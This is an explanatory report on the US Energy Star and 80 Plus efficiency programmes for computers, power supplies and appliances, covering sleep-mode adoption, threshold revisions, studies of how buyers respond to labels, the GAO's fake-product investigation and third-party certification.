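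One large office in the 2003 audit required employees to switch off their monitors, and its security guards switched off any they noticed still running. The auditors found only 29% of the monitors off. Another 65% were asleep, and employees and guards had probably seen the blank screens and assumed these monitors were off.

The savings also gave companies little reason to investigate. In 1996 the researchers valued them at about $4 a year for each computer and monitor in the offices they metered, and $20 under their typical pattern, including reduced air conditioning. Paying a technician to fix one machine could easily cost more than that. The expense made sense only if a company could change thousands of similar machines at once.

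### Getting sleep switched on

In 2001 the EPA launched the Million Monitor Drive, a campaign to enable sleep mode on a million monitors within a year. It started with monitors because they generally used more energy than computers and because IT managers had fewer objections. The agency offered EZ Save, a free program that let an administrator change the settings on a whole network from one server, and a web tool for individuals. Ford, General Electric, Citigroup, Harvard and New York City's schools were among those that pledged to take part.

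Less than four years later, the EPA reported that organisations had enabled sleep on 6.4 million monitors and saved an estimated 660 million kWh, or about 103 kWh per monitor. Ryan and colleagues put the count at nearly 10 million by the end of 2005. The EPA gave no estimate of how many of those monitors would have slept anyway. The success rate in LBNL's audits rose from 56% to 72%, but the two audits covered different buildings, and offices were also replacing Windows NT during those years. The campaign probably sped up a change already under way.

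Sleep mode was harder to enable on computers. The EPA released EZ GPO, a free tool that let administrators turn on computer sleep across a network and made it work on logged-off machines. Organisations downloaded it more than 20,000 times between June 2003 and 2006, but the EPA later said that limits in the operating systems had made the results only partly successful.

Commercial programs could wake sleeping machines for updates. Administrators could also use Wake-on-LAN, which wakes a computer with a special network message, but manufacturers usually shipped it switched off, and it was difficult to turn on across a mixed set of machines. Because General Electric's computers were so similar, the company was able to enable sleep on 75,000 of them after a pilot test, without extra calls to its help desk.

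Microsoft could fix some of the faults by changing Windows. According to Ryan and colleagues, its plans for Windows Vista included making sleep the default when users turned their machines "off", stopping programs from blocking sleep and letting administrators control the settings with standard tools. The EPA credited Microsoft with using later versions of Windows to solve many of the remaining problems.

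The government also changed its instructions to federal agencies. The 1993 order had required suppliers to ship computers with sleep already on, which did not help if an agency then loaded its own software. President Bush's order of January 2007, *EO 13423*, required each agency to enable the Energy Star feature on its computers and monitors. A later order extended this duty to all eligible electronics, as EPA's *Enabling ENERGY STAR Power Management Features* (2013) explained. These orders applied to machines in use, where the savings occur, but their effect on the national figures must have been small because federal agencies bought only a small share of the country's computers.

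By 2012 the EPA estimated that enabled monitors and computers together were saving more than 10 billion kWh a year. Six years earlier, its staff and consultants had estimated that sleep on all office desktops alone could save 26 billion. (Their note lists 911 million office computers, but the calculation works only with about 91 million.)

Sleep became common on monitors partly because a sleeping monitor doesn't interfere with anything else. Nobody needs to update a monitor at night, and it wakes when the user returns, so IT departments could make sleep part of their standard configuration. Sleep was also common on office printers. In the 2000 audit, 96% of the sleep-capable printers whose settings the team could read had it enabled, and at one site an outside contractor left the printers on their factory settings.

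Default settings worked when nobody had a reason to change them. On office computers, the IT department's standard configuration replaced the manufacturer's settings and became the effective default. Energy Star certified the computer as it left the factory, so the label did not cover the IT department's changes.

A better default would still have left some computers awake. In the Californian study, Pixley and colleagues gave some users a program that showed how long their computers sat idle and encouraged them to change the settings. These users' computers saved an average of 23.7% more energy than a control group's. But on more than half of the computers with sleep enabled, something blocked sleep at least once, and 27% spent far more time idle than their settings should have allowed.

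## Tiered ratings and rising thresholds

By 2007 nearly every office computer on sale met the Energy Star specification, so buyers could no longer use the mark to find an efficient one. The EPA responded by raising its thresholds. 80 Plus, the rating scheme for computer power supplies, kept its original threshold and added higher grades above it.

### How the EPA sets and revises a threshold

The EPA usually picks a level that about a quarter of the product models on the market can meet when the specification takes effect. If forty desktops drew between 45 and 100 watts when idle, the limit would be near the tenth-lowest reading.

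The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Program Strategic Vision and Guiding Principles* (2012) sets conditions for Energy Star thresholds. Buyers must recover any extra cost through lower bills, generally within two to five years. Qualifying products must work as well as ordinary ones, and more than one manufacturer must be able to make them, so the agency does not adopt a threshold that only one company's patented technology could meet.

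Under the same policy, the EPA reviewed fast-changing products such as displays every two years. It reviewed slower-changing ones every three years, or when qualifying models reached about 35% of the market. The EPA's *How a Product Earns the ENERGY STAR Label* now gives 50% as the market share at which the agency considers a revision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*, the 35% figure applies to longer-lived products such as home appliances, and the 50% figure to many others.

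The agency does not always revise a threshold quickly when most products meet it. Qualifying televisions held more than 90% of their market for some time because the next large saving was in the power a television uses while switched on, and the agency first needed a test that compared different screen technologies fairly.

The EPA has also had to lower a threshold. Energy Star once required oil furnaces to turn 90% of their fuel's energy into useful heat. Builders in the north-eastern states could not find qualifying furnaces, so they installed ones that met only the legal minimum of 78%. In 2006 the EPA cut the requirement to 83%, which about a quarter of models could meet.

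Sometimes the EPA retires a label. It proposed dropping the one for traffic signals after Congress made the Energy Star level the legal minimum in 2005. It ended the label for external power adapters in 2010 because the market had already switched to efficient ones, according to its *ENERGY STAR History and Major Milestones*.

### Version 4.0

The computer specification in force from July 2000, Version 3.0, required little beyond a sleep mode. The EPA announced a revision in August 2004 and published the final text in October 2006. The EPA's *Computers Specification* archive lists a preliminary draft, three numbered drafts, a set of proposed limits, a final draft and seven rounds of written comments. Dell, HP, Intel, AMD, Japan's trade ministry and the European Union all commented. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wrote the draft test for idle power. The agency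 published power readings for existing desktops and notebooks alongside the drafts, so commenters could see how many models would meet each proposed limit. Manufacturers then had nine months before Version 4.0 took effect on 20 July 2007.

The new version cut the sleep limit for desktops to 4 watts and added two requirements for the hours when a computer is awake. Its internal power supply had to be at least 80% efficient at 20%, 50% and 100% of its rated output, and the whole machine had to stay under an idle limit. The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Program Requirements for Computers* set that limit according to a desktop's features:

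| Category | Features | Idle limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any desktop outside B and C | 50 W |
| B | More than one processor or processor core, and at least 1 GB of memory | 65 W |
| C | More than one processor or core, a graphics chip with over 128 MB of its own memory, and two of: 2 GB of memory, high-definition TV or video capture, two hard disks | 95 W |

The categories stopped the label from favouring basic computers, but they also meant that a basic desktop idling at 55 watts failed while a powerful one idling at 90 watts passed. A dual-core machine that idled at 55 watts with half a gigabyte of memory could qualify if its maker added another half gigabyte, because its limit would rise by 15 watts.

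Manufacturers tested their own machines. If the first unit came within 10% of the idle limit, they had to test another, and both had to pass. A model that had qualified under Version 3.0 lost the mark unless it met the new limits, although units assembled before 20 July 2007 were not affected.

The new requirements saved energy without any action by users or IT departments. *80 PLUS*, a 2008 conference paper, estimated that an 80%-efficient power supply saved 85 kWh a year per desktop and that the idle limits saved another 65 kWh. Rasmussen and Wickes, who wrote the paper, worked at Ecos Consulting, the firm that ran 80 Plus. In LBNL's 2003 audit, sleep mode was saving an average of only about 14 kWh per desktop.

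The 85 kWh figure may be somewhat high. It corresponds to saving 16 watts for about 5,300 hours, or 60% of the year. The later *80 PLUS Market Progress Evaluation Report #5* (Frank, Van Clock and colleagues, 2013) cited five studies in which computers were off or in a low-power state at least half the time. Saving 16 watts for half the year would come to 70 kWh.

Version 4.0 also tried to increase the use of sleep mode. Desktops had to ship with sleep set to start within 30 minutes, and those sold to organisations had to ship with Wake-on-LAN switched on. The EPA aimed for a national enabling rate of 40% by 2010, 60% by 2012 and more than 80% by 2014, but it estimated a rate of 25% for office desktops in 2012.

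### The missing benchmark

Version 4.0 included a second stage, planned for January 2009, that would require computers to deliver a minimum amount of performance per unit of energy. The EPA left the required amount blank because it had no benchmark to measure it. BAPCo, an industry consortium that writes performance tests for PCs, was developing one called EEcoMark, but its members decided not to submit it when the EPA needed it. The agency instead used new idle limits that would pick out the most efficient machines.

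The resulting Version 5.0 took effect in July 2009, six months later than planned. The label still rewarded computers for using little power when idle and did not measure how efficiently they worked. Idle power was a reasonable proxy for the efficiency of office PCs, which are idle for much of the time they are on. It would suit AI accelerators less well, because a busy accelerator uses most of its energy on computation.

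By Version 6.1, in force from September 2014, the EPA had adopted a yearly energy budget, as the EPA's *Computer Key Product Criteria* describes. The test estimates annual use from the power drawn in each state and an assumed share of the year spent in it:

Annual energy (kWh) = 8.76 × (off power × off share + sleep power × sleep share + long-idle power × long-idle share + short-idle power × short-idle share)

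Power is in watts, and the factor 8.76 converts watts of constant power into kilowatt-hours a year. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2015/1402* (2015), which brought the same specification into EU law, defines short idle as idle with the screen on and long idle as idle with the screen dark, after about fifteen minutes.

Suppose a desktop is off for 45% of the year, drawing 1 watt, asleep for 5%, drawing 2 watts, in long idle for 15%, drawing 25 watts, and in short idle for 35%, drawing 28 watts. It averages 14.1 watts, or about 124 kWh a year, and idling accounts for 96% of that. Later versions of Energy Star made assumptions about how people use their computers, which the EPA had avoided in 1992, so a computer's score depends on the standard hours assumed for each mode as well as on its design.

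### Paying for better power supplies

A power supply converts alternating current from the wall into the low-voltage direct current that a computer's parts use, and loses some of the energy as heat. Its efficiency is the power it delivers divided by the power it draws. Frank and colleagues wrote that supplies in desktops and servers had traditionally been 65% to 70% efficient. Wickes, Rasmussen and Schare, in *How do Upstream Buy-down Programs Work*, reported that efficiencies of 45% to 65% were not uncommon.

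Computer makers told Ecos that customers did not ask for efficiency and that suppliers lacked the technology. Power supply makers said that computer makers would not pay for efficiency. Ecos and EPRI wrote a test method so that buyers could compare power supplies. In 2004 Ecos launched 80 Plus to certify power supplies that were at least 80% efficient at 20%, 50% and 100% load.

Electric utilities funded rebates of $5 per desktop and $10 per small server, which went to the computer maker instead of the shopper because the maker chose the power supply. An efficient supply cost up to 30% more, which added $10 to $20 to the price of a finished computer. The rebates covered only some of that cost and, at their widest, reached areas with 17% of the US population, so a large manufacturer had little reason to change a national product line.

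Seasonic certified the first power supply in February 2005, but only 34 models had passed by early 2006. Small computer assemblers joined first. HP signed up at the end of 2006, shortly after the EPA announced that Version 4.0 would require 80%-efficient power supplies, and Dell followed in early 2007. By mid-2008, 622 models had been certified.

80 Plus also influenced Energy Star. EPA staff told Frank and colleagues that 80 Plus had given them a complete proposal, with a test procedure and savings estimates, when computer makers were objecting to the power supply requirement. The staff thought Version 4.0 would not have covered power supplies otherwise. The evaluators judged that the EPA would probably have added the requirement between 2009 and 2011 anyway, so 80 Plus brought it forward by two to four years.

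### From bronze to titanium

80 Plus added bronze, silver and gold grades from 2008 and platinum by 2010. Titanium followed in 2011 for servers and in 2014 for desktops, according to CLEAResult's *80 PLUS certification program timelines and milestones*. CLEAResult, an energy-services company, now runs the scheme. An EPA document lists these minimum efficiencies for desktop supplies on North American 115-volt power:

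| Grade | 10% load | 20% load | 50% load | 100% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bronze | – | 82% | 85% | 82% |
| Silver | – | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Gold | – | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Platinum | – | 90% | 92% | 89% |
| Titanium | 90% | 92% | 94% | 90% |

A supply's size affects whether it runs at the loads in the table. A 500-watt supply that delivers 40 watts to an idling desktop is running at 8% load, below every load in the table. The scheme began recording efficiency at 10% load for desktops in 2011 and added results at 5% load and at no load to its reports in 2023. CLEAResult now also lists 10% load in the basic 80% requirement.

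Each step up the scale saves less than the one before. Suppose a computer's parts need 100 watts. At 80% efficiency, the supply draws 100 ÷ 0.80 = 125 watts and loses 25. The table gives the losses for other supplies, and the yearly saving if the computer runs for 2,000 hours at this load:

| Efficiency | Drawn from the wall | Lost as heat | Saving from the step up | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
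| 70% | 142.9 W | 42.9 W | – | – |
| 80% | 125.0 W | 25.0 W | 17.9 W | 36 kWh |
| 90% | 111.1 W | 11.1 W | 13.9 W | 28 kWh |
| 94% | 106.4 W | 6.4 W | 4.7 W | 9 kWh |

At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, raising power supply efficiency from 90% to 94% saves the computer's owner about $1.40 a year, which makes the upgrade hard to justify on a cheap desktop. The same improvement would save about 41,400 kWh a year, worth over $6,000, in a rack of AI servers whose parts need 100 kilowatts day and night.

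The scheme's newest grade, Ruby, is for data centres. CLEAResult announced it in 2025, and according to TechSpot it requires 90% efficiency at 5% load, 91% at 10%, 95% at 20%, 96.5% at 50% and 92% at full load. These requirements apply at the higher voltages that data centres use, so they can't be compared directly with the desktop figures. Delta (2025) announced the first certified model, a 5,500-watt supply for AI servers.

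### Did the grades raise the market?

Power supplies with 80% efficiency spread quickly once Energy Star required them. In 2007, makers claimed rebates on sales equal to about 0.5% of the market. The Northwest Energy Efficiency Alliance (NEEA), a non-profit that was the first to fund 80 Plus, estimated a share of at least 11% in 2008 by a broader measure. By 2013, Frank and colleagues put the share at 80% to 85% of desktops in an evaluation that NEEA funded.

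Researchers concluded from interviews that Energy Star drove the growth in efficient power supplies for ordinary PCs, which made up 70% to 90% of the market. The 80 Plus brand mattered more for high-performance PCs, whose makers used it as a sign of quality. Cost kept efficient supplies out of most of the remaining machines.

The improvement also reached computers without the Energy Star mark. In 2012, 70% of desktops sold to businesses qualified for Energy Star, but only 28% of those sold to households did. At most 70% of all desktops could therefore have qualified, so at least a tenth must have had an efficient power supply without qualifying. Makers were building fewer different models, which probably put the better supply into some unlabelled machines.

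There is less evidence about the higher grades. Version 5.0 raised the Energy Star requirement to bronze, which moved ordinary PCs up one grade. Frank and colleagues recommended gold for the next version, but Version 6.1 kept an 85% minimum, the bronze figure at half load. The evaluators could not trace the growth of each grade because the 80 Plus database did not record when models were certified. A sample of 33 supplies published by the EPA included 16 bronze, eight gold, four platinum, three standard, one silver and one titanium, but it was not chosen to represent sales.

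The grades above bronze seem mainly to have divided the market. Power supply makers told the evaluators that they risked falling behind rivals if they had no products in the top grades, so the scale did encourage better designs. But most buyers of ordinary PCs got what Energy Star required.

In 2011 the EPA introduced a higher mark, ENERGY STAR Most Efficient, which recognises the best products in selected categories, such as televisions, refrigerators and clothes washers. The agency resets the criteria every year, so it can keep rewarding leading products without changing the ordinary threshold. This gives makers a reason to improve products that already have the basic mark.

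### Revising too often or too late

Each revision costs manufacturers money because they may have to redesign products, test them again and withdraw the mark from models that still sell well. Since 2011, an independent body has also had to certify Energy Star products. Testing and certifying a power supply under 80 Plus costs $3,500 to $8,000. Wickes and colleagues noted that suppliers won or lost major contracts over differences of pennies per unit.

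These costs can lead manufacturers to resist a revision until it changes very little. NEEA's *ENERGY STAR Windows Doors and Skylights Version 7.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that window makers objected to a proposed limit on heat loss, arguing that it would require large investments and make windows too expensive to pay for themselves. The EPA settled on a weaker specification. The share of qualifying windows usually falls when a new specification takes effect, but an EPA staff member said that this time it hardly changed. The agency began preparing the next revision in 2014, soon after finishing this one.

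The label is less useful to buyers when its requirements are revised late. Wickes and colleagues found that large companies assumed their Version 3.0 computers were already efficient enough, although that specification did not cover power supplies. Despite the EPA's policy of reviewing fast-changing products every two years, new computer requirements did not follow that pace, taking effect in 1999, 2000, 2007, 2009, 2014 and 2018.

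Americans bought about 31 million desktops in 2008. If a quarter of them each saved 150 kWh a year by meeting Version 4.0, the total savings would be roughly 1.2 billion kWh a year, or nearly 5 billion over a four-year life. A one-year delay would have lost those lifetime savings, though some of the computers would have improved anyway.

Adding a grade spares manufacturers much of this disruption, because products keep the grades they have already earned. But the names of the lower grades can then mislead buyers. Bronze was a distinction in 2008, but a year later it was the minimum for the power supply in an Energy Star desktop. A shopper who sees a bronze badge today may not realise that it is the second-lowest grade for desktop supplies, with four above it.

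## Whether buyers used and could trust the label

Shoppers comparing logos did little to spread sleep mode or better power supplies. The label ought to matter more to people buying appliances for their own homes, because they pay the running costs themselves, and most of the good evidence is about these buyers.

Comparing sales of labelled and unlabelled appliances is not enough to show whether buyers used the label, because the two groups differ in other ways. Labelled refrigerators, for example, are more likely to have a stainless steel finish and a metal door handle, so buyers who pay more for one may want the steel finish rather than the label. Researchers need to study products that gain or lose the label but otherwise stay the same.

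### Refrigerators that lost the label

On 28 April 2008 Energy Star began requiring full-size refrigerators to use 20% less electricity than the legal maximum, up from 15%. Of the 2,524 models on the US market that year, 1,278 lost the label. Shops had to remove or cover the logo on those models, so the same shop sold identical refrigerators first with the label and then without it.

Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used this change to measure what the label was worth to buyers. The study covered about 45,000 refrigerator purchases in each of three income groups, made at a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011. All the buyers owned single-family houses, and such owners usually pay their own electricity bills.

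Refrigerators cost around $1,300 on average, and the label was worth an average of about $30 to households earning under $50,000, $45 to those earning between $50,000 and $100,000, and $57 to those earning $100,000 or more. Each of these label values combines people who shop in very different ways, and Houde built a statistical model to separate them.

The model relies on the fact that the label is either present or absent, while running costs vary continuously. Electricity prices in the data ranged from 3 to 42 cents per kWh, so an inefficient refrigerator cost far more to run in some counties than in others. A buyer who works out running costs responds to that difference and ignores the logo. One who relies on the label treats all labelled models as equally efficient and loses interest in a model when its logo comes off. Someone who uses neither responds only to price and other features.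 Houde estimated the mix of buyers that best explained the sales:

| Household income | Relied on running cost | Relied on the label | Used neither | Extra that label users would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

Between a tenth and a fifth of buyers relied on the label, and they valued it at far more than the electricity it saved. In 2008 the average labelled refrigerator used 500 kWh a year and the average unlabelled one 568 kWh. At the average price of 11.3 cents per kWh, the difference saves $7.70 a year, or $138 over the 18 years that Houde assumes a refrigerator lasts. The sums in the last column are in addition to these savings. Houde suggests that these buyers may enjoy owning a green product or may see the logo as a sign of general quality, but sales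 data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In the model, the lowest-income buyers as a group behaved as if a dollar saved next year were worth about 75 cents today, a discount rate of 34%. Among buyers who considered running costs at all, the rate was 3% to 8%, depending on income. Much of the apparent impatience therefore came from people who ignored energy costs, and the label did not influence them either.

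Houde then simulated the same market without the label and found buyers slightly better off, by about $5 in the two lower income groups and $12 in the highest. Without the label, some buyers who had relied on it would have worked out running costs instead, and others would have stopped overpaying. Even when Houde excluded the overpayment, the label left buyers $1 to $3 worse off each.

These small losses don't show that the label failed. The simulation held makers' products and prices fixed, so the benefits it attributed to the label excluded any efficiency that makers had already added to earn it. They also excluded reduced pollution. The simulation treated the large sums that label users would pay as a mistake, so if those buyers did get lasting satisfaction from a labelled product, the label was worth more to them than the simulation allowed.

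### Designing to the threshold

Makers responded to the label more uniformly than shoppers did. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011. Most models clustered at one of two points, just meeting either the legal minimum or the Energy Star threshold. When the threshold rose from 10% to 15% better than the minimum in 2004, and to 20% in 2008, the upper cluster moved with it. Makers usually had a year's notice and introduced models that met the new threshold within that year.

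This is good evidence that the label changed what makers built, though few models went beyond the threshold unless the EPA had announced a stricter one. Clothes washers and dishwashers clustered less tightly at their thresholds, which Houde thinks are harder to hit exactly because they combine energy and water use.

Each major maker sold both labelled and unlabelled refrigerators. According to Houde, they used the label to find customers who would pay more, and sold them better-equipped refrigerators at higher prices. In one set of models, 25% of the refrigerators that met the 2008 threshold were stainless steel, which does not improve efficiency, compared with 9% of those that had never qualified.

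To estimate how much of the higher price was due to the label itself, Houde first examined the refrigerators that lost it in 2008. Relative to other models, their list prices fell by 2% to 6% and the prices shoppers paid fell by 1% to 3%, mostly because the other models' prices rose. When Houde compared them only with models that kept the label, the effect on the price paid was too small to distinguish from zero in some versions of the analysis.

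A cleaner test came in January 2010, when 21 models from two brands lost the label without warning because an incorrect test procedure had understated their electricity use. List prices fell by about 6% and stayed down. The retailer's own prices also fell but recovered after about twelve weeks. Shops also had to put corrected EnergyGuide labels on these models, so the price drops reflect both the loss of the Energy Star label and the higher electricity figures.

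Houde also found 50 pairs of refrigerators that shared a brand, size, layout and features but used different amounts of electricity. The seller's markup over the wholesale price was 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points higher on a labelled model, after allowing for the difference in electricity use. Houde estimated the label's overall price premium at 1% to 6%. In national sales data for 2005 to 2011, the premium was 4% to 5% for refrigerators and about 8% for clothes washers and dishwashers.

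The matched pairs don't support Houde's conclusion that sellers captured most, if not all, of the savings on electricity. The models in a pair differed by an average of 80 kWh a year, which Houde values at about $100 over a refrigerator's life. They cost around $1,000, so the saving was about 10% of the price, while the markup differed by 1% to 3%, or $10 to $30. On those figures buyers kept most of the saving, unless the maker also charged the retailer a higher wholesale price, which a comparison of markups would miss.

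An earlier draft by Houde (2013) estimated the label's overall effect, this time letting makers change their products and prices. In that analysis, the label benefited the economy as a whole, but most of the gain went to firms' profits, and buyers would have been better off without it. Both estimates of a loss to buyers depend on the structure of Houde's models. The clustering of products at the threshold is the firmer finding because it does not depend on that structure.

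### Experiments with other labels

Sales records show how buyers respond to existing labels. To compare alternatives, Newell and Siikamäki ran a survey experiment, described in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior* (2013). They asked 1,248 owners of single-family homes to choose a water heater, according to their article in *Resources* magazine, *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior*. Each respondent saw one of several randomly assigned labels. Nobody had to buy anything, so the experiment measured what people said they would do.

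Newell and Siikamäki compared how much more people would pay for an efficient heater with the value of its future savings. That value depends on the discount rate. At 5%, a $100 saving ten years from now is worth $61 today, and at 10% it is worth $39.

At a 5% discount rate, respondents who saw only the EnergyGuide label undervalued efficiency by a third. Adding the Energy Star mark or a European-style letter grade brought choices roughly into line with the lowest lifetime cost. But respondents' own measured discount rates were on average much higher than 5%. Judged by those rates, the same labels led people to overvalue the savings by about 35%, as Resources reported. Whether the mark corrected a mistake or caused one therefore depends on whether policymakers apply a 5% rate to everyone or accept people's impatience as a legitimate preference.

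In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, Davis and Metcalf (2016) tested a change to the EnergyGuide label, which estimates running costs from the national average price of electricity. Some participants instead saw costs calculated for their own state. They spent about as much on efficiency overall as the other participants, but spending was higher in states with heavy use and high prices, where it saved the most, and lower in states where it saved little. Davis and Metcalf estimated that the savings would exceed any reasonable cost of printing state-specific labels.

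The Energy Star logo cannot be adapted in this way because it is the same in every state. It gives an efficient model the same endorsement in a county where electricity costs 3 cents as in one where it costs 42 cents, although the saving is fourteen times larger in the second. An accelerator's energy use per token can vary as widely with its workload, so a single mark for AI hardware would have a similar weakness.

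### Differences behind the mark

A pass-or-fail label does not distinguish a product that narrowly misses the threshold from the least efficient one on sale. In Houde's 2008 data, the refrigerators that lost the label used an average of 520 kWh a year, only 20 kWh more than those that had it. After April they were unlabelled, as were models that averaged 568 kWh. A shopper who relied only on the logo could not have told these two groups apart. The averages are not adjusted for refrigerator size.

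A large refrigerator with the Energy Star label may use more electricity than a small one without it. Energy Star sets its requirement as a percentage below the legal maximum, which rises with the refrigerator's volume and also depends on where the freezer is and whether there is an ice maker. The desktop categories in Version 4.0 had the same effect.

Buyers also can't tell from the logo how exclusive it is, because it looks the same whether most models qualify or only a few. According to *Energy Star* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the EPA estimated that more than 87% of standard dishwashers would meet the requirements the Department of Energy had set in 2008. The EPA replaced these with requirements that it expected only 21% to meet. For gas furnaces, it chose a level that only 8% to 13% of available models could reach.

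The EPA responded with the Most Efficient mark, initially intended for about the top 5% of products in a category. By August 2011, 78 models in five categories had earned it. Many of the companies GAO interviewed thought the mark might devalue the ordinary label by creating two classes of Energy Star product. Participants in twelve focus groups that the EPA held before the launch generally did not expect it to harm the label.

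Houde suggested replacing the yes-or-no label with letter grades like those in Europe, but buyers might not pay close attention to the grades either. Houde cites research on the Swiss car market, where grades ran from A to G but only A-rated cars sold for more. Buyers there seem to have treated the scale as pass-fail, with only an A passing.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

All this evidence assumes that the labelled products were efficient. For most of the programme's first two decades, buyers largely had to take the makers' word for this. A company signed a partnership agreement and submitted a form with its product's energy figures, and in most categories nobody checked the figures before the product carried the logo. The EPA tested no labelled products from 1992 to 2001. From 2002 to 2009 it tested 244 models, while the number of qualifying models grew to more than 40,000.

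GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover investigation the agency began in June 2009. Its investigators invented four manufacturing companies, gave each a website and a rented mailbox, and applied to join the programme. All four became partners within two weeks and gained access to the logos before any of their products had been approved. Nobody from the programme telephoned them or visited their addresses.

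The investigators then submitted 20 invented products with figures that met the requirements. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It also approved a clock radio called "Black Gold", which was described as running on petrol and had the dimensions of a small generator. An automated system had handled the submission and passed only unusual energy figures to staff. EPA officials thought it likely that nobody had read the description.

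One fake company's website illustrated its room air cleaner with a photograph of a space heater that had a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. The programme approved the air cleaner in eleven days. Officials questioned a dehumidifier that was claimed to be 20% more efficient than the best similar product on their list, but accepted an email from the fake company confirming the figure.

Independent checks worked when officials carried them out. Only four of the 20 products needed third-party verification. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after they contacted the Home Ventilating Institute, the designated tester, and learned that it had never tested the fan. They also rejected a compact fluorescent bulb because it had no certification from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner needed a safety file number from a testing company, but officials accepted the maker's assurance instead.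 The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among those that received no answer.

Relying on the Energy Star website, real businesses asked to buy products from two of the invented companies, and one request was for large, recurring orders of a power adapter. Buyers of several of the fake products would also have qualified for tax credits or state rebates.

The investigation showed that a dishonest company could easily obtain the label, but not how many real companies had done so. GAO did not test any products on sale. Officials from both agencies replied that competitors test one another's products and report false claims. A rival had in fact reported the understated figures that led to the 21 refrigerators losing their label in January 2010. The Department of Energy ordered LG to remove the label from some of its refrigerators by 20 January 2010, and the department and LG went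 to court over how to test them.

Reports from rivals come only after products are on sale, and only if a rival has a reason to pay for the tests. Some application forms also carelessly cited the wrong part of the federal code when warning that false statements were a crime.

### Testing by outsiders

In September 2009, six months before GAO published its findings, the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed to require testing in accredited laboratories. Earlier criticism from auditors had prompted the agreement, but the publicity around GAO's findings probably made the reform harder to postpone.

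Since 1 January 2011, makers have had to send new products to an EPA-recognised laboratory for testing. An independent certification body then reviews the results and decides whether the product meets the specification. Accreditation organisations check the competence of both the laboratories and the certifiers. The programme now has more than twenty certification bodies and more than 500 laboratories, according to ENERGY STAR. In most categories, the testing requirement closed the route that GAO's investigators had used, because a laboratory cannot test a product that does not exist.

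Certification bodies also test products after they go on sale. In many categories, ENERGY STAR requires them to test at least 10% of models each year. The EPA may nominate up to half of the models tested, and the certifiers choose the rest at random. Whenever possible, they take the products from shops or warehouses so makers cannot supply a specially prepared unit.

The number of units a laboratory tests depends on the product. For computers and other products without a federal minimum standard, the maker qualifies a model with one test. The later check also uses one unit, which must meet the specification with no allowance for variation. If the maker qualified a model by testing several units, the certifier obtains four. The laboratory tests one and stops if that unit passes or misses the requirement by less than 5%. Otherwise, it tests the other three and applies a statistical rule to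 the results.

ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* requires a certifier that finds a failure to report it to the EPA within two business days. When the scheme began, the maker had 20 days to respond. If the EPA disqualifies the model, the maker must stop using the logo on it. The EPA cannot fine the maker under the Energy Star law, and relies on its trademark and the partnership agreement for enforcement.

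EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023, five times as many as the EPA had tested in the eight years to 2009, and that 94% complied. The agency disqualified 74 models that year, of which 45 were lighting products. Only 132 of the models tested were lamps, light fittings or light strings, so the failure rate outside lighting was under 3%, though this is approximate because some of the disqualified models had failed tests in earlier years. The certifiers tested 77 computers, 61 displays and nine servers, and one computer, one display and no servers lost the label.

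A 94% compliance rate is reassuring but hard to interpret. If the EPA picks products it suspects for testing, the tested models will fail more often than labelled products in general. The figure also counts every model equally, regardless of how many units it sold. The rate seems to have changed little since the scheme's early days. SNIPS NEWS's *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) reported 97.2% for heating and cooling products in 2012, four percentage points above the programme's average.

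There is no comparable rate from before 2011, so nobody can say how much third-party certification improved compliance. The evidence is better for compact fluorescent bulbs. From 2013, the EPA required brands whose supplier had a poor record to test more of that supplier's bulbs and to document better quality control. According to ENERGY STAR, disqualifications then fell "meaningfully". The EPA later applied extra oversight to LED bulbs.

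GAO interviewed companies and other participants about the programme's changes, which included outside testing. Those interviewed, among them a random sample of 23 manufacturers, valued the brand and said its loss would hurt their business. Some manufacturers nevertheless said they might label fewer products because of the expense of certification. Others objected that the programme was voluntary only in name, since they needed the label to sell in many markets, yet had no independent body to hear an appeal when the EPA disqualified a product. GAO recommended that the EPA consider creating such a body, and the agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

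### Dependence on the government

The federal government owns Energy Star's trademark, sets its specifications and enforces them. The programme is cheap to keep. From 2007 to 2011, the EPA and the Department of Energy together received between $55 million and $61 million a year for it. It is also easy to threaten, because an administration can propose to end it without changing the law that created it.

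Donald Trump's first administration questioned whether taxpayers should pay for the programme and proposed charging companies a licence fee instead. Houde simulated such a fee for refrigerators in the 2022 paper. The fee could easily have covered the programme's costs, but sellers would have passed almost all of it on to buyers. Higher prices would have led fewer people to choose labelled models, and there would have been a small net loss to society at every fee level Houde tried.

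Trump's second administration went further in 2025, proposing no money for the EPA office that housed Energy Star in its fiscal 2026 budget, according to Utility Dive, a trade news site. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, had also talked of moving the programme to the Department of Energy or privatising it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026). Congress instead provided $33 million, a little over half the combined budget of 2011 before adjusting for inflation, and required the administration to spend it.

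Two months later the administration made the Department of Energy (DOE) the programme's lead agency under EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), which took effect on 3 March 2026. DOE will take over the trademark, the partnership agreements with manufacturers and the databases. The memorandum runs for ten years, but it is not legally binding, and either agency can leave with 365 days' notice.

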